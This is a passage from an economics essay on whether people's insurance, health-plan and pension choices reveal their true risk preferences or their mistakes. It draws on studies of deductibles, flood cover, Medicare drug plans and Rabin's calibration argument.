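Home insurance choices are harder to judge, because a low deductible does pay off in a bad year. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) studied about 50,000 customers of a large American insurer, who could choose among four deductibles. Schilbach reproduces the main figures.

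| Deductible | Share of customers | Average years with the insurer | Claims a year per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17% | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| $500 | 48% | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| $250 | 35% | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| $100 | 0.3% | 13.2 | 4.7 |

The average customer could get a policy with a $1,000 deductible for about $615 a year, or pay $100 more to reduce the deductible to $500. At 4.3 claims a year per 100 customers, the extra cover saves a customer an average of $21.50 a year. A typical customer who buys it will make a claim about once in 23 years, so she spends about $2,300 to save $500. The extra cover would be worthwhile for someone who didn't mind risk only if her chance of a claim were at least 20% a year.

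This isn't a dominated choice, because in a year with a claim she comes out $400 ahead. But the caution needed to justify it is extraordinary. For the woman with $400,000, γ would have to be roughly 900. If she were that cautious, she would swap an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 for a certain $50,039. Sydnor concludes that the standard model gives implausibly large values. (Matthew Rabin had shown in 2000 that any attempt to explain caution over small sums in this way leads to similar absurdities.)

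How long customers had been with the insurer also poses a problem for asymptotic choice, the idea that experienced people's behaviour is the best guide to what they want. Customers with a $250 deductible had been with the company for 13.5 years on average, against 5.1 years for those with a $1,000 deductible. The $250 group was also about ten years older, and older people may be more cautious. But many of them may have picked the deductible long ago, when $250 was worth more, and renewed it ever since.

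Not everyone seems to dislike deductibles. *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* describes an experiment that told participants the chance and cost of an illness and asked them to choose a health plan twice. It found no strong bias towards low deductibles. Even when a low deductible was the better option, only slightly more than half of participants chose it. The experimenters changed only the default plan between rounds, yet 42% of participants changed their choice. Sydnor's customers may have overestimated how often they would need to claim, which is harder to do when you are told the odds. The low deductible may also have been the familiar option for those customers.

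### Floods people forget

People don't insure every large loss as readily as they pay for low deductibles, so an observer can't simply conclude that they are very cautious. Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, and homeowners have to decide each year whether to buy separate cover from a federal programme. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked how many bought it before and after large regional floods from 1990 to 2007.

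The number of policies per person in flooded communities rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its starting level a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. Price can't explain the rise and fall, because the programme doesn't raise a community's premiums after a flood. Nor had the risk changed much. Most communities already had decades of flood records, and one more flood added little to them.

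Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in places that did not flood but shared a local television market with a flooded community. The increase was no bigger in towns whose flood history closely resembled that of the flooded community. People seem to have responded more to the news of a flood than to what it implied about their own risk.

Gallagher simulated homeowners who used all the records since 1958 to estimate their risk, and they didn't behave like the real ones. A model in which people give more weight to recent floods fitted better. This could mean that residents forget, or that people who remember the flood move away and newcomers don't know about it. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, as one would expect if newcomers were the reason, but counties with many new arrivals didn't show a larger jump after a flood. Under either explanation, people buy cover according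 to what they have recently seen, so it matters little which is right to an observer who wants to know what a household prefers.

Going without flood insurance can be a sound choice. The programme charges most owners 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, and few floods destroy a whole house. If the woman with $400,000 and a γ of 1 faced a 1% yearly chance of $60,000 in damage, cover would be worth about $650 to her. Her average loss would be $600 a year, so the programme would charge at least $780, and she would be right to refuse. She would have a much stronger reason to buy if a flood could destroy most of the house. Gallagher thinks that discounting past floods probably leads people to buy too little cover, though some may buy too much just after a flood.

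Some homeowners don't know that they are underinsured. In *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder report that three-quarters of American homeowners are confident that their insurance would fully replace their house after a disaster. Yet for decades, survivors of major disasters have routinely found that they had too little cover to rebuild. An economist who looked only at these homeowners' policies might conclude that they had chosen to bear the risk.

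### Can one level of caution explain both?

Economists still use insurance contracts to measure how cautious people are. In *Economics of Property Insurance*, for example, Jung and Jung (2025) estimate risk aversion from the home-insurance contracts of millions of American households. The method works best if a household has one stable level of caution and roughly correct beliefs about its risks.

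The deductible and flood evidence is hard to reconcile with those assumptions. If the woman with $400,000 had the γ of 900 needed to justify her $500 deductible, she would pay more than $299,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing her $300,000 house. With a γ that high, she would not leave a house near a river uninsured. If her γ were 1, she might sensibly skip expensive flood insurance, but she would never pay $100 for cover worth $21.50.

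Sydnor and Gallagher studied different households, so comparing their results doesn't prove that the same people overpay for low deductibles and fail to insure against floods. Some households may simply be more cautious about both. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) at first seems to support that view. It covers more than 100,000 flood policies in which each household chose both a deductible and a limit on how much the insurer would pay. Over 94% took one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77% insured their home for at least the full cost of replacing it. The median household needed a γ of 108 to justify its deductible and at least 112 to justify its limit, so its caution looks almost the same for small and large losses.

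But Collier and colleagues studied only people who had bought flood insurance, and a γ above 100 is far too high to be believable even for them. A model that let households exaggerate small probabilities explained their choices much better. In that model, the median household faced a 1.33% yearly chance of a flood but chose its deductible as if the chance were 10% and its limit as if it were 3.3%, so a single wrong belief about the chance of a flood wouldn't explain both choices.

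Differences between nervous and relaxed people also can't explain the rise and fall that Gallagher found. A household whose caution and beliefs stay the same should make the same decision every year at the same price. If beliefs were fixed, a town would have to become more cautious after a flood and then gradually less cautious. More likely, its residents' idea of the risk changed, or different residents arrived. Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad found a similar problem in health insurance, where accounting for what employees misunderstood about their plans sharply reduced estimates of how risk-averse they were.

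### Does choosing every year help?

Rarity can't explain all of these mistakes. American employees usually choose a health plan every year, and homeowners usually choose flood cover every year, so both get far more practice than someone choosing a pension payout. Most employees at the firm with 48 plans still didn't move to a better plan the following year.

Health plan choices mainly show what happens when feedback is poor. An employee sees her own medical bills but not what she would have paid under another plan. If she falls ill, she may notice that her low deductible saved her $250 but not that she paid an extra $528 in premiums, because the money was deducted from her pay in small amounts. A year of experience can therefore make a dominated plan look like a good one.

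Economists disagree about how much people learn from such choices, and the main dispute concerns Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Since 2006 its members have been able to buy drug cover from competing private insurers and to switch plans each year. Jonathan Ketcham, Claudio Lucarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D*, followed members through the first two years. They measured overspending, which is how much more a person paid in premiums and drug costs than she would have paid in the cheapest plan available to her. Overspending fell by $298 on average in the second year, and it fell for 81% of members. People who had overspent more were more likely to switch plans, as one would expect if they were responding to their losses.

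In *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (2016), Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber found that the savings people missed grew over a longer period. The growth came mostly from changes in the plans on offer rather than changes in how people chose among them, and they found little sign that people had become better at choosing.

The two measures can give different results for the same person. Suppose a woman pays $1,600 for her plan and drugs when another plan would have cost her $1,000. The next year her insurer cuts its prices, and she pays $1,300 while the other plan still costs $1,000. Ketcham and colleagues would count this as an improvement because her overspending has halved, even though she did nothing. Abaluck and Gruber would find no learning, because they ask whether she now chooses better from the same set of plans. If a cheaper plan had appeared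 instead, her overspending would have risen without her becoming any worse at choosing.

The second measure is more relevant to whether practice teaches people to choose. But it depends more on a model of what people should want from a plan, and Ketcham and other economists have argued that researchers using such models can mistake a preference they left out for an error. The first measure needs fewer assumptions, but it covers only the first two years of a new programme, when people had the most room to improve. Those who did worst at the start would also tend to improve by chance alone.

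Both findings could be right if some people corrected an expensive first choice and then stopped looking, as many participants did in the experiment with fictional fruits. Members who stay with a plan for years may be satisfied, or they may never have seen what the alternatives would cost them. Researchers have therefore tried sending them letters that compare the costs.

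## How can a mistake be told from an unusual preference?

In an experiment published in 2012, Jeffrey Kling and colleagues sent Medicare members a letter showing how much they would save in the cheapest drug plan available to them. Of these members, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of those whose letter only told them where to look up such figures. The information changed some minds, but nearly three-quarters of those who got it kept their plan. Some may have liked their insurer, and others may have thrown the letter away.

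An observer can always find a preference that explains a choice. A woman who overpays for her drug plan may like the colour of the membership card. This is implausible, but a record of which plan she picked cannot rule it out. An economist who accepts every such explanation will never find a mistake, but rejecting them all would mean treating everybody with unusual tastes as confused.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

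It might seem that watching the woman for longer would reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it need not, even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. They divide any explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R scores how good each action is for her in each situation. The planner p turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all her errors and biases. An explanation fits if

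p(R) = π

where π is her policy, the full list of what she does in each situation. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Any R will fit with some planner, because a planner can ignore R altogether and simply produce the behaviour that the observer saw.

Suppose a 65-year-old refuses every annuity she is offered. Each row below explains her refusals equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
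|---|---|
| To leave money to her children | She picks the best option |
| A secure income for life | She misjudges what the payments are worth |
| To refuse annuities, and nothing else | She picks the best option |
| Nothing at all | She refuses automatically |
| To leave her children as little as possible | She always picks the worst option for her own aims |

Other behaviour may count against one version of a story. If she has never given her children any money, the first row looks less likely. But an observer can keep that version by adding that she is bad at giving money away while she is alive.

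Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. A sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour can be reversed so that she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants. The behaviour stays the same, and the program needs only a short extra instruction. Simplicity therefore can't show whether she wants to enrich her children or to impoverish them.

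Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong answer. The third and fourth rows need very little beyond a list of what she does, so their programs are about as short as any can be. A realistic account of human error would need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it changes their price for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the realistic account is longer, but they argue for it at length, and I know of no simple one.

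In practice, nobody believes that the woman is trying to impoverish her children. People reject such explanations at once, and mostly agree about which to reject. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that these can't have come from observing behaviour alone.

For the woman who refuses annuities, the shared assumptions rule out the last three rows but not the first two, which are the ones an adviser or a pension regulator cares about. Telling those two apart requires more specific assumptions. An observer might assume that a mother who is saving for her children would say so if asked, or that a woman with no heirs who understood the payments would buy an annuity at a fair price. A survey answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if people mostly mean what they say.

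### Tests and their assumptions

Economists use several signs to identify mistakes, and each depends on an assumption that choices alone can't confirm.

| Sign of a mistake | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|
| She picks a dominated option | The comparison includes everything she cares about |
| She chooses differently when only the description changes | Both descriptions offer her the same thing |
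| She changes her choice after a neutral explanation | The explanation informed her without steering her |
| People who understand the choice better choose differently | They otherwise want the same things as she does |
| She later regrets her choice | She is judging the decision and not her luck, and her tastes haven't changed |

Testing for dominance requires the mildest assumption, that hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same thing. The dominated health plans are therefore some of the best evidence of error, although a few employees may have paid extra to avoid thinking about money whenever they saw a doctor. A cheaper mortgage with no fees comes close to dominating the old one, since the only reasons left to refuse it are paperwork and distrust. But the test can't be used on most annuities, because a buyer who dies early would have done better with cash. It can also show that an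 option was wrong but not which one was best, since an employee who should have left her dominated plan might have been best off in any of several others.

Checking for consistency is more useful for annuities because it requires no view of how much income a person ought to have. When people ask over four times as much to sell an income as they would pay to buy it, at least one of the prices must be wrong as a measure of what the income is worth to them. But the check doesn't show which price is wrong, and a person can pass it and still be badly mistaken. A man who believes that insurers never pay will put the same low value on an annuity however the question is worded.

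Explaining a choice to people can show which way they were going wrong, as when most employees dropped their dominated health plans after learning what each plan would cost them. But an explanation can also persuade people who weren't making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people for the rational answer to the Allais paradox and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. They may have recognised an error or given way to a confident argument. A researcher can check by giving other people an equally good argument for the opposite answer and seeing whether as many switch. People who don't change their minds may have understood the explanation and disagreed, or they may not have understood it.

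Researchers can look for mistakes by comparing people who understand a choice with people who don't. This avoids the risk of persuading anyone, but the two groups may want different things. For instance, people who are good with numbers tend to be richer, and richer people need insurance against small losses less. The comparison is more convincing when the groups differ in whether they know a specific fact. Knowing that two health plans cover the same doctors, for example, probably has little to do with a person's tastes.

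Regret is the least useful sign of a mistake in these decisions, though it seems the most natural one. It mostly follows bad luck, and a borrower who never discovers that she overpaid won't regret it. Regret is better evidence when it concerns something the person could have known at the time, such as a fee she overlooked.

These tests can fail for different reasons, so they are more convincing when their results agree, as they largely do for dominated health plans. The evidence on annuities shows that many people struggle to value a lifelong income, but it doesn't show that a particular person was wrong to refuse one.

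### When misinformation looks like caution

Economists have measured how far an observer can go wrong by treating mistakes as preferences. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied an American firm whose roughly 55,000 employees could choose between two health plans. Both plans covered the same treatments from the same doctors. The generous one had no deductible. Under the high-deductible plan, a family paid the first $3,750 of its costs, then 10% of further costs until it had spent $6,250 in total. In return, the firm put $3,750 into a health savings account for the family. A family that chose this plan would therefore end the year between $3,750 better off and $2,500 worse off.

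Only 11% of employees chose the high-deductible plan in 2011. In hindsight, about 60% would have saved money with it if they had made typical use of the savings account's tax advantages, and 35% would have done so without any extra contributions of their own. An economist with only these records would probably conclude that the employees were very cautious. That would be a little surprising, because about half of them earned at least $125,000 a year and the most a family could lose was $2,500.

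Handel and Kolstad also used a survey to get information that records of choices don't contain. In early 2012, a few months after employees had picked their plans, the firm's insurance administrator surveyed 4,500 of them, and 1,661 replied. The researchers matched each person's answers to their plan choices and medical claims. They had deliberately surveyed extra members of the high-deductible plan, so they weighted the replies to match the whole workforce.

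Many employees knew very little about the plan they had turned down. Only about a third of all employees knew that both plans covered the same doctors. Among those in the generous plan, 29% expected the other plan to involve more than 20 hours of paperwork and administration, compared with 6% of people who had been in the other plan for at least a year.

To see how much this mattered, Handel and Kolstad estimated employees' caution in three ways. They first assumed that everyone was fully informed and made a new choice each year. They then allowed for inertia, which they measured by comparing existing employees, who kept their old plan if they did nothing, with new employees, who had to choose. Finally, they added the survey answers, so they could attribute part of a person's choice to what she didn't know or to the hassle she expected.

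They express the results as a gamble. A person has an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing some other amount, L. How large can L be before she refuses? In their model, someone with caution a is indifferent when

½ exp(-1000a) + ½ exp(aL) = 1

The choices alone imply that a, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, is 0.0016 on average. Someone with that coefficient who is offered an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing L would accept a loss of up to $367, because exp(-1.6) is 0.202 and exp(0.0016L) must therefore be 1.798. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

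| What the estimate takes into account | Largest loss the average employee would accept |
|---|---|
| Choices and medical claims | $367 |
| Also inertia | $812 |
| Also misinformation and expected hassle | $920 |

The last figure is $913 in the working paper's introduction but $920 in its detailed results. In the published article, Handel and Kolstad (2015) again conclude that the survey measures help predict choices and meaningfully change the estimates of risk aversion.

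Most of the change comes from inertia, which an economist can estimate without a survey if the firm has enough new employees. But the survey answers alone could account for nearly all of the change. When Handel and Kolstad included them without the separate estimate of inertia, the figure was $914. The false belief with the largest effect was that the generous plan covered more doctors. People who believed this valued the high-deductible plan at about $2,300 less than people who knew the truth.

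In 2013 the firm withdrew the generous plan and moved everyone to the other one. Handel and Kolstad estimated how much the added risk would harm the average employee. Their estimate was $511 using choices alone, $148 after accounting for inertia, and $62 after also accounting for the survey answers. Relying on choices alone would therefore have overstated the harm about eightfold.

These estimates also depend on assumptions. Employees answered the survey after choosing, and some may have given answers that justified their choice. But those in the generous plan mostly said they were "not sure" about the other plan's terms, and 71% knew one of that plan's advantages, that unspent money in its savings account carried over to the next year. A more serious problem is that the model assumes misinformed people are no more cautious than informed ones. If cautious people avoid an unfamiliar plan and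 never read about it, the model will count some of their caution as ignorance. Overestimating the amount of paperwork is a mistake, but disliking paperwork is not. At this firm, misinformation pushed people towards more insurance, but elsewhere it could push them towards less and make them look less cautious than they are.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

Handel and Kolstad assume that each employee has a definite level of caution, separate from her false beliefs. Many psychologists share Bernheim's doubt that people have a ready-made ranking of their options. These psychologists think people often construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind.

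In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy each of several products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because people's prices are sensible relative to one another but their general level depends on an arbitrary number.

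Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis later reported much weaker effects, in 2012, from similar tests with ordinary goods. But even a moderate effect is a problem for anyone who studies rare decisions, because someone selling a pension income for the first time has little to compare an offer with, unlike a shopper who has seen the price of a keyboard before. If the seller has no settled value for that income, two inconsistent prices don't show that she has misreported what it is worth to her.

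The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. A woman can't know in advance what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't put a value on it. Asking parents whether they are glad they had children doesn't settle the question, because becoming parents may have changed their standards. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally in such cases if they choose in order to discover what the new life is like.

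One reply is that the woman should treat her future tastes like any other uncertainty and learn from how similar people have fared. Paul thinks this would mean giving up her own point of view on one of the most personal choices she will make. That objection has some force for parenthood but much less for a pension. Even with a pension, though, a healthy 60-year-old doesn't know how much she will care at 90 about travel, privacy or a better nursing home, and those feelings affect how much income she should secure. Someone who buys a dominated health plan has no such future tastes to discover, because she will have the same doctors and less money.

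The economist Robert Sugden has the most direct objection to looking for true preferences. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argues that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational person inside each of us, trapped in a shell of psychological error, and try to recover what that person wants by removing the errors. But psychologists have found no such person, and economists have not explained what reasoning would give that person consistent preferences.

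Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden give the example of a man called Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. They ask what Joe would do if he had perfect information, attention and self-control. He might still want cake more when it is in front of him. That would not be a logical error, so correcting his reasoning would not necessarily leave him with a single preference. Sugden would rather judge an economy by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they turn out to want.

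This is a strong objection to calling every inconsistent choice a mistake. It works less well against the evidence about health plans, because an employee who thinks her plan covers extra doctors is wrong about the plan, whereas Joe is not wrong about the cake. We can correct her without assuming that a rational person inside her has a complete ranking of everything, as long as she would rather not pay for doctors she can already see. More opportunities would not help her much either, since she could already have chosen the cheaper plan.

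### Ranking options only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare without assuming that people have true preferences underneath their choices. They separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions", such as the default, the wording or a number she has just seen. These conditions can change her choice, but an outsider choosing on her behalf would have no reason to care about them. One option ranks above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If her choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave the options unranked.

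They prove that nobody who follows such a ranking can replace A with B, B with C and C with A, and count each step as an improvement. They also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices leaves open every comparison that theirs does.

Suppose a person would pay at most $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and at most $56 after seeing a high one. She is better off buying it at $10 and better off without it at $70. At $30 her choices conflict, so the method gives no answer. If the number only moved her limit from $35 to $37, few prices would be left without an answer, and the results would be almost the same as in ordinary economics. When choices conflict more widely, the method gives little guidance. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if an observer counted every conceivable choice, the conflicts might make choice almost useless as a guide to welfare.

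The survey prices for annuities show a further difficulty. Someone with the median answers would pay $3,000 to gain $100 a month for life but would want $13,750 to give it up. At $8,000, she would neither buy the income nor sell it, so the method leaves income and cash unranked. At the actuarial value of $16,855, she would refuse to buy but would sell. Because these choices agree, the method ranks the cash above the income. Yet at either price, she may have refused because she couldn't work out what the payments were worth.

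Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to set aside choices that a person made when she was confused or manipulated, but they ask for a clear justification each time. Without the choices she made in confusion, the ranking at $16,855 might disappear or reverse. To exclude those choices, though, the observer first has to identify the confusion from evidence outside the choices themselves, such as whether she knew how long the payments would last or changed her answer once someone explained them.

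## Do small, frequent choices predict large, rare ones?

If a pension choice is so hard to interpret, it may be better to learn what a person wants from decisions she makes often. A woman who insures her phone and turns down small bets looks cautious. An economist could estimate how cautious she is and use the figure to work out which pension would suit her. Researchers commonly take an estimate of risk aversion from one setting and use it in a model of another, as Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) note in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* This works only if the formula used to estimate caution still gives sensible answers for larger amounts, and if people's caution carries over from one kind of decision to another.

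### Refusing to risk $100

In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that the standard formula can fail badly when the amounts are large. Suppose a woman would refuse a coin toss in which she either loses $100 or gains $110, however rich or poor she was, and that she judges a bet by the total wealth it would leave her with. Her utility U is concave, meaning each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before.

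If her wealth is w, her refusal means that the $110 is worth no more to her than the $100:

U(w + 110) - U(w) ≤ U(w) - U(w - 100)

Write U'(w) for her marginal utility, the value of one more dollar at wealth w. Each of the 110 dollars she might gain is worth at least U'(w + 110), and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most U'(w - 100). Therefore

110 × U'(w + 110) ≤ 100 × U'(w - 100)

U'(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × U'(w - 100)

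These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so whenever she becomes $210 richer, an extra dollar loses at least one-eleventh of its value to her. These losses compound. Once she is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most 39% of what it is worth to her now, because (10/11)^10 is 0.386. Once she is $21,000 richer, it is worth less to her than a hundredth of a cent is now.

Even an unlimited prize therefore has a limited value to her. Measured in dollars at their present value to her, it is worth at most

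210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ...) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

By contrast, a dollar becomes at least 10% more valuable to her with every $210 she loses. By this calculation, losing about $1,650 would hurt her more than winning any prize could please her.

A finer count brings the figure down to $1,000. Let one unit be the value to her of the last $100 she owns.

- Gains: the first $110 is worth at most 1 unit, because she refuses the bet. She would refuse again if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it, which is at most 10/11 of a unit. All possible gains together are worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ... = 11 units.
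- Losses: the first $200 costs her at least 2 units. She would still refuse the bet if she were $200 poorer, so each $100 below that point is worth at least 1.1 units. Each further $200 costs at least 10% more than the $200 before it, and a loss of $1,000 costs at least 2 + 2.2 + 2.42 + 2.66 + 2.93 = 12.2 units.

Since 12.2 is more than 11, she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, though plenty of people would refuse the original bet. An economist who fitted this curve to her small choices would describe them accurately but give absurd advice about bets ten times larger.

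Risk aversion inferred from large decisions doesn't predict small ones either. With a relative risk aversion (γ) of 1, a plausible figure for large decisions, a woman with $400,000 should accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $100.03. A more general theory of choice doesn't easily solve this problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many alternatives to expected utility theory.

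### Why people refuse

Rabin thought the main reason was loss aversion, meaning people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from where they are now and give losses more weight. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the woman will refuse to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for $2,500, so her caution carries over to larger bets without becoming absurd.

Suppose a person's small bets show that she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. To apply that weight to a large decision, an observer has to know what she counts as a loss, which is obvious with a coin toss but much less so with a pension. If she sees the $100,000 price of an annuity as a loss, its payments must be worth $200,000 to her before she will buy. If she sees the $100,000 as money she already meant to spend in retirement, she loses nothing by buying. Her small bets don't show which view she will take. They also don't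 show whether the extra weight on losses should count when judging her interests, since the sting of losing $100 may be gone by the next morning, while a badly chosen pension can last thirty years.

Rabin and Richard Thaler also blamed narrow framing, the habit of judging each risk on its own. A single coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 is not very tempting. But someone who accepted 1,000 such bets over her life would gain $5,000 on average and have only about a 7% chance of ending up behind. If she would want the whole series once she saw it that way, her refusals of single bets are poor evidence of how much risk she wants to bear. Scaling them up would apply a habit that costs her a few dollars at a time to decisions about her life savings. She can't count on hundreds of other houses or pensions to even out her luck, so some extra caution about large decisions is sensible, but an observer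 can't tell how much from the small bets she refuses.

Other economists have questioned the assumption that she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, but a somewhat weaker assumption leads to a similar result. Someone who refuses it only while she has less than $300,000 would, with $290,000, still turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. If she refuses only near her present wealth and would accept if she were a little richer, the absurd predictions no longer follow. But then her refusal today is a poor guide to what she would do with slightly more money, let alone with a pension pot.

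James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj objected that the problem arises only when utility depends on total wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006) explains their argument that a theory based on the utility of income avoids it. Under such a theory, a person could be wary of losing $100 from this month's income whatever her wealth. This is a fair defence of expected utility as a general idea, but it has the same drawback as loss aversion for an observer who wants to predict large choices from small ones, because he must know which amounts the person treats as income and what she compares them with.

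### Six choices by the same employees

Even without a formula that works at every scale, small choices might show who is cautious. Einav and colleagues tested this with 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium company. The employees chose their levels of health, prescription drug, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance, and how to invest their retirement contributions. The options for each benefit differed only in how much financial risk they left with the employee, so the researchers could rank them from safest to riskiest. Alcoa had introduced new options or new prices for all the insurance in 2004, so employees were less likely to be simply keeping an old choice.

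Employees who took less risk than their colleagues with one benefit tended to take less risk with the others, but the strength of the link varied between pairs of benefits. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that someone in the more cautious half of employees on one choice is also in the more cautious half on the other, assuming that caution follows a bell curve. If two choices were unrelated, this chance would be 50%.

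| Choices compared | Rank correlation | Chance of being in the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability cover | 0.59 | 71% |
| Health and prescription drug cover | 0.40 | 64% |
| Health and dental cover | 0.24 | 58% |
| Health and short-term disability cover | 0.23 | 58% |
| Health cover and retirement investments | 0.06 | 52% |

The correlation averaged 0.19 across all fifteen pairs. It fell only slightly when Einav and colleagues used two other statistical methods to account for each employee's predicted and actual claims, so differences in health don't seem to explain it.

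A correlation as low as 0.19 can occur even when people are perfectly consistent. Suppose a firm prices dental cover so high that only the most cautious of 100 employees buys it, and drug cover so low that only the least cautious refuses it. Each employee is equally cautious in both choices, yet the correlation between the choices is just 0.01.

Einav and colleagues therefore compared their results with fairer benchmarks than a perfect correlation of 1. An employee's other benefit choices predicted each insurance choice at least four times as well as age, sex, pay and other personal details. The correlation between the same person's health plan choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after Alcoa redesigned the menu, was only 0.20. Between 2004 and 2005, when the menu stayed the same, similar correlations were 0.85 to 0.9, presumably because most people left their plan alone. Data from only the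 later years would have made these employees' preferences look very firm.

Retirement investments were the exception. The five insurance choices together explained only 0.4% of the variation in how employees invested, while personal details explained 4.3%. Of the six decisions, retirement investing was the most like the rare choices an observer would want to predict.

The link between employees' choices of health cover and investments was somewhat stronger among those who seemed more likely to understand their finances. In one set of estimates, the correlation was 0.08 for employees who adjusted their investments during the year and 0.05 for those who didn't. Mistakes may hide part of a general attitude to risk. But 0.08 is still very low, so there is little sign that better-informed employees' choices would have been easy to predict.

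Some of the consistency across the insurance choices may also come from how employees fill in forms. Employees made all five choices in the same enrolment period and on the same worksheet, and 26% took the safest option every time. That 26% may have been very cautious, or they may have ticked the box for the most cover without comparing prices. Einav and colleagues ruled out default options as the explanation, because the correlations rose slightly when they removed employees who might just have accepted the defaults.

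### Ranking people is easier than measuring them

Einav and colleagues also tested whether a single level of risk aversion could explain all six of an employee's choices. They worked out the range of risk aversion that would justify each choice and checked whether the six ranges overlapped. The ranges overlapped for only about 5% of employees.

The share rose to about 30% when the researchers allowed each kind of decision its own distortion, the same for every employee. To fit as many people as possible, they had to assume that employees chose health cover as if their medical bills would be about half their actual size, and dental cover as if their dental bills would be 50% larger than they actually were. Most of the increase came from adjusting for retirement investments, which alone raised the share to 28%.

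In the raw data, more than half of employees chose the safest health cover and 70% chose the safest dental cover, but 41% put none of their retirement contributions into the safest funds. Someone who had estimated their caution from their insurance choices would have expected far more of them to avoid shares.

A distortion that everyone shares does much less harm to a ranking, because only errors that differ between people disturb it. If everyone at the firm thinks dental bills are twice as high as they are, they will all tend to buy more cover than they need, but the most cautious will still want the most. An observer who doesn't know about the false belief can still rank them correctly, but he will overestimate each person's caution.

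A ranking is also less useful for giving advice. Knowing that a woman is more cautious than 80% of her colleagues doesn't show whether she should put a tenth of her savings into an annuity or half. The 30% figure is a generous estimate of consistency, because Einav and colleagues chose the adjustments that made it as high as possible.

### From dented cars to lawsuits

Car and home insurance allow a closer comparison, because the same household often buys both and chooses a deductible for each. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) compares three such choices, two for cars and one for the home. Each deductible again implies a range of possible levels of caution. If a household's car deductible fits a γ between 40 and 90, for example, and its home deductible fits one between 120 and 300, no single level of caution explains both.

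The data did not fit the idea that households were equally cautious in all three choices. Many seemed more cautious about their home than about their car. This could be a real preference, since a home may matter more to people than a car, although money from a claim is worth the same whichever policy it comes from. The test also assumed that households knew their true chance of making a claim, so a household that overestimated the risk to its home would look more cautious than it was.

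Some economists respond to such results by making the model of choice more flexible. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, allow households to depart from expected utility in several ways, but assume that each household's preferences are the same across three kinds of insurance. This assumption helps them narrow down what those preferences could be. It is a reasonable way to learn more from a few similar choices, but it is not evidence that preferences are stable. In more recent models, some people can use different utility functions in different settings.

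None of these comparisons covers a large difference in stakes. At Alcoa, the extra cover cost employees from under $100 to about $1,000 a year on average, and car and home deductibles usually differ by a few hundred dollars. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) comes closer to the question that matters for a mortgage or a pension. It compares households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance, which pays if a customer injures someone or damages their property. Liability limits involve higher stakes than deductibles because a lawsuit can ruin a household whose limit is too low.

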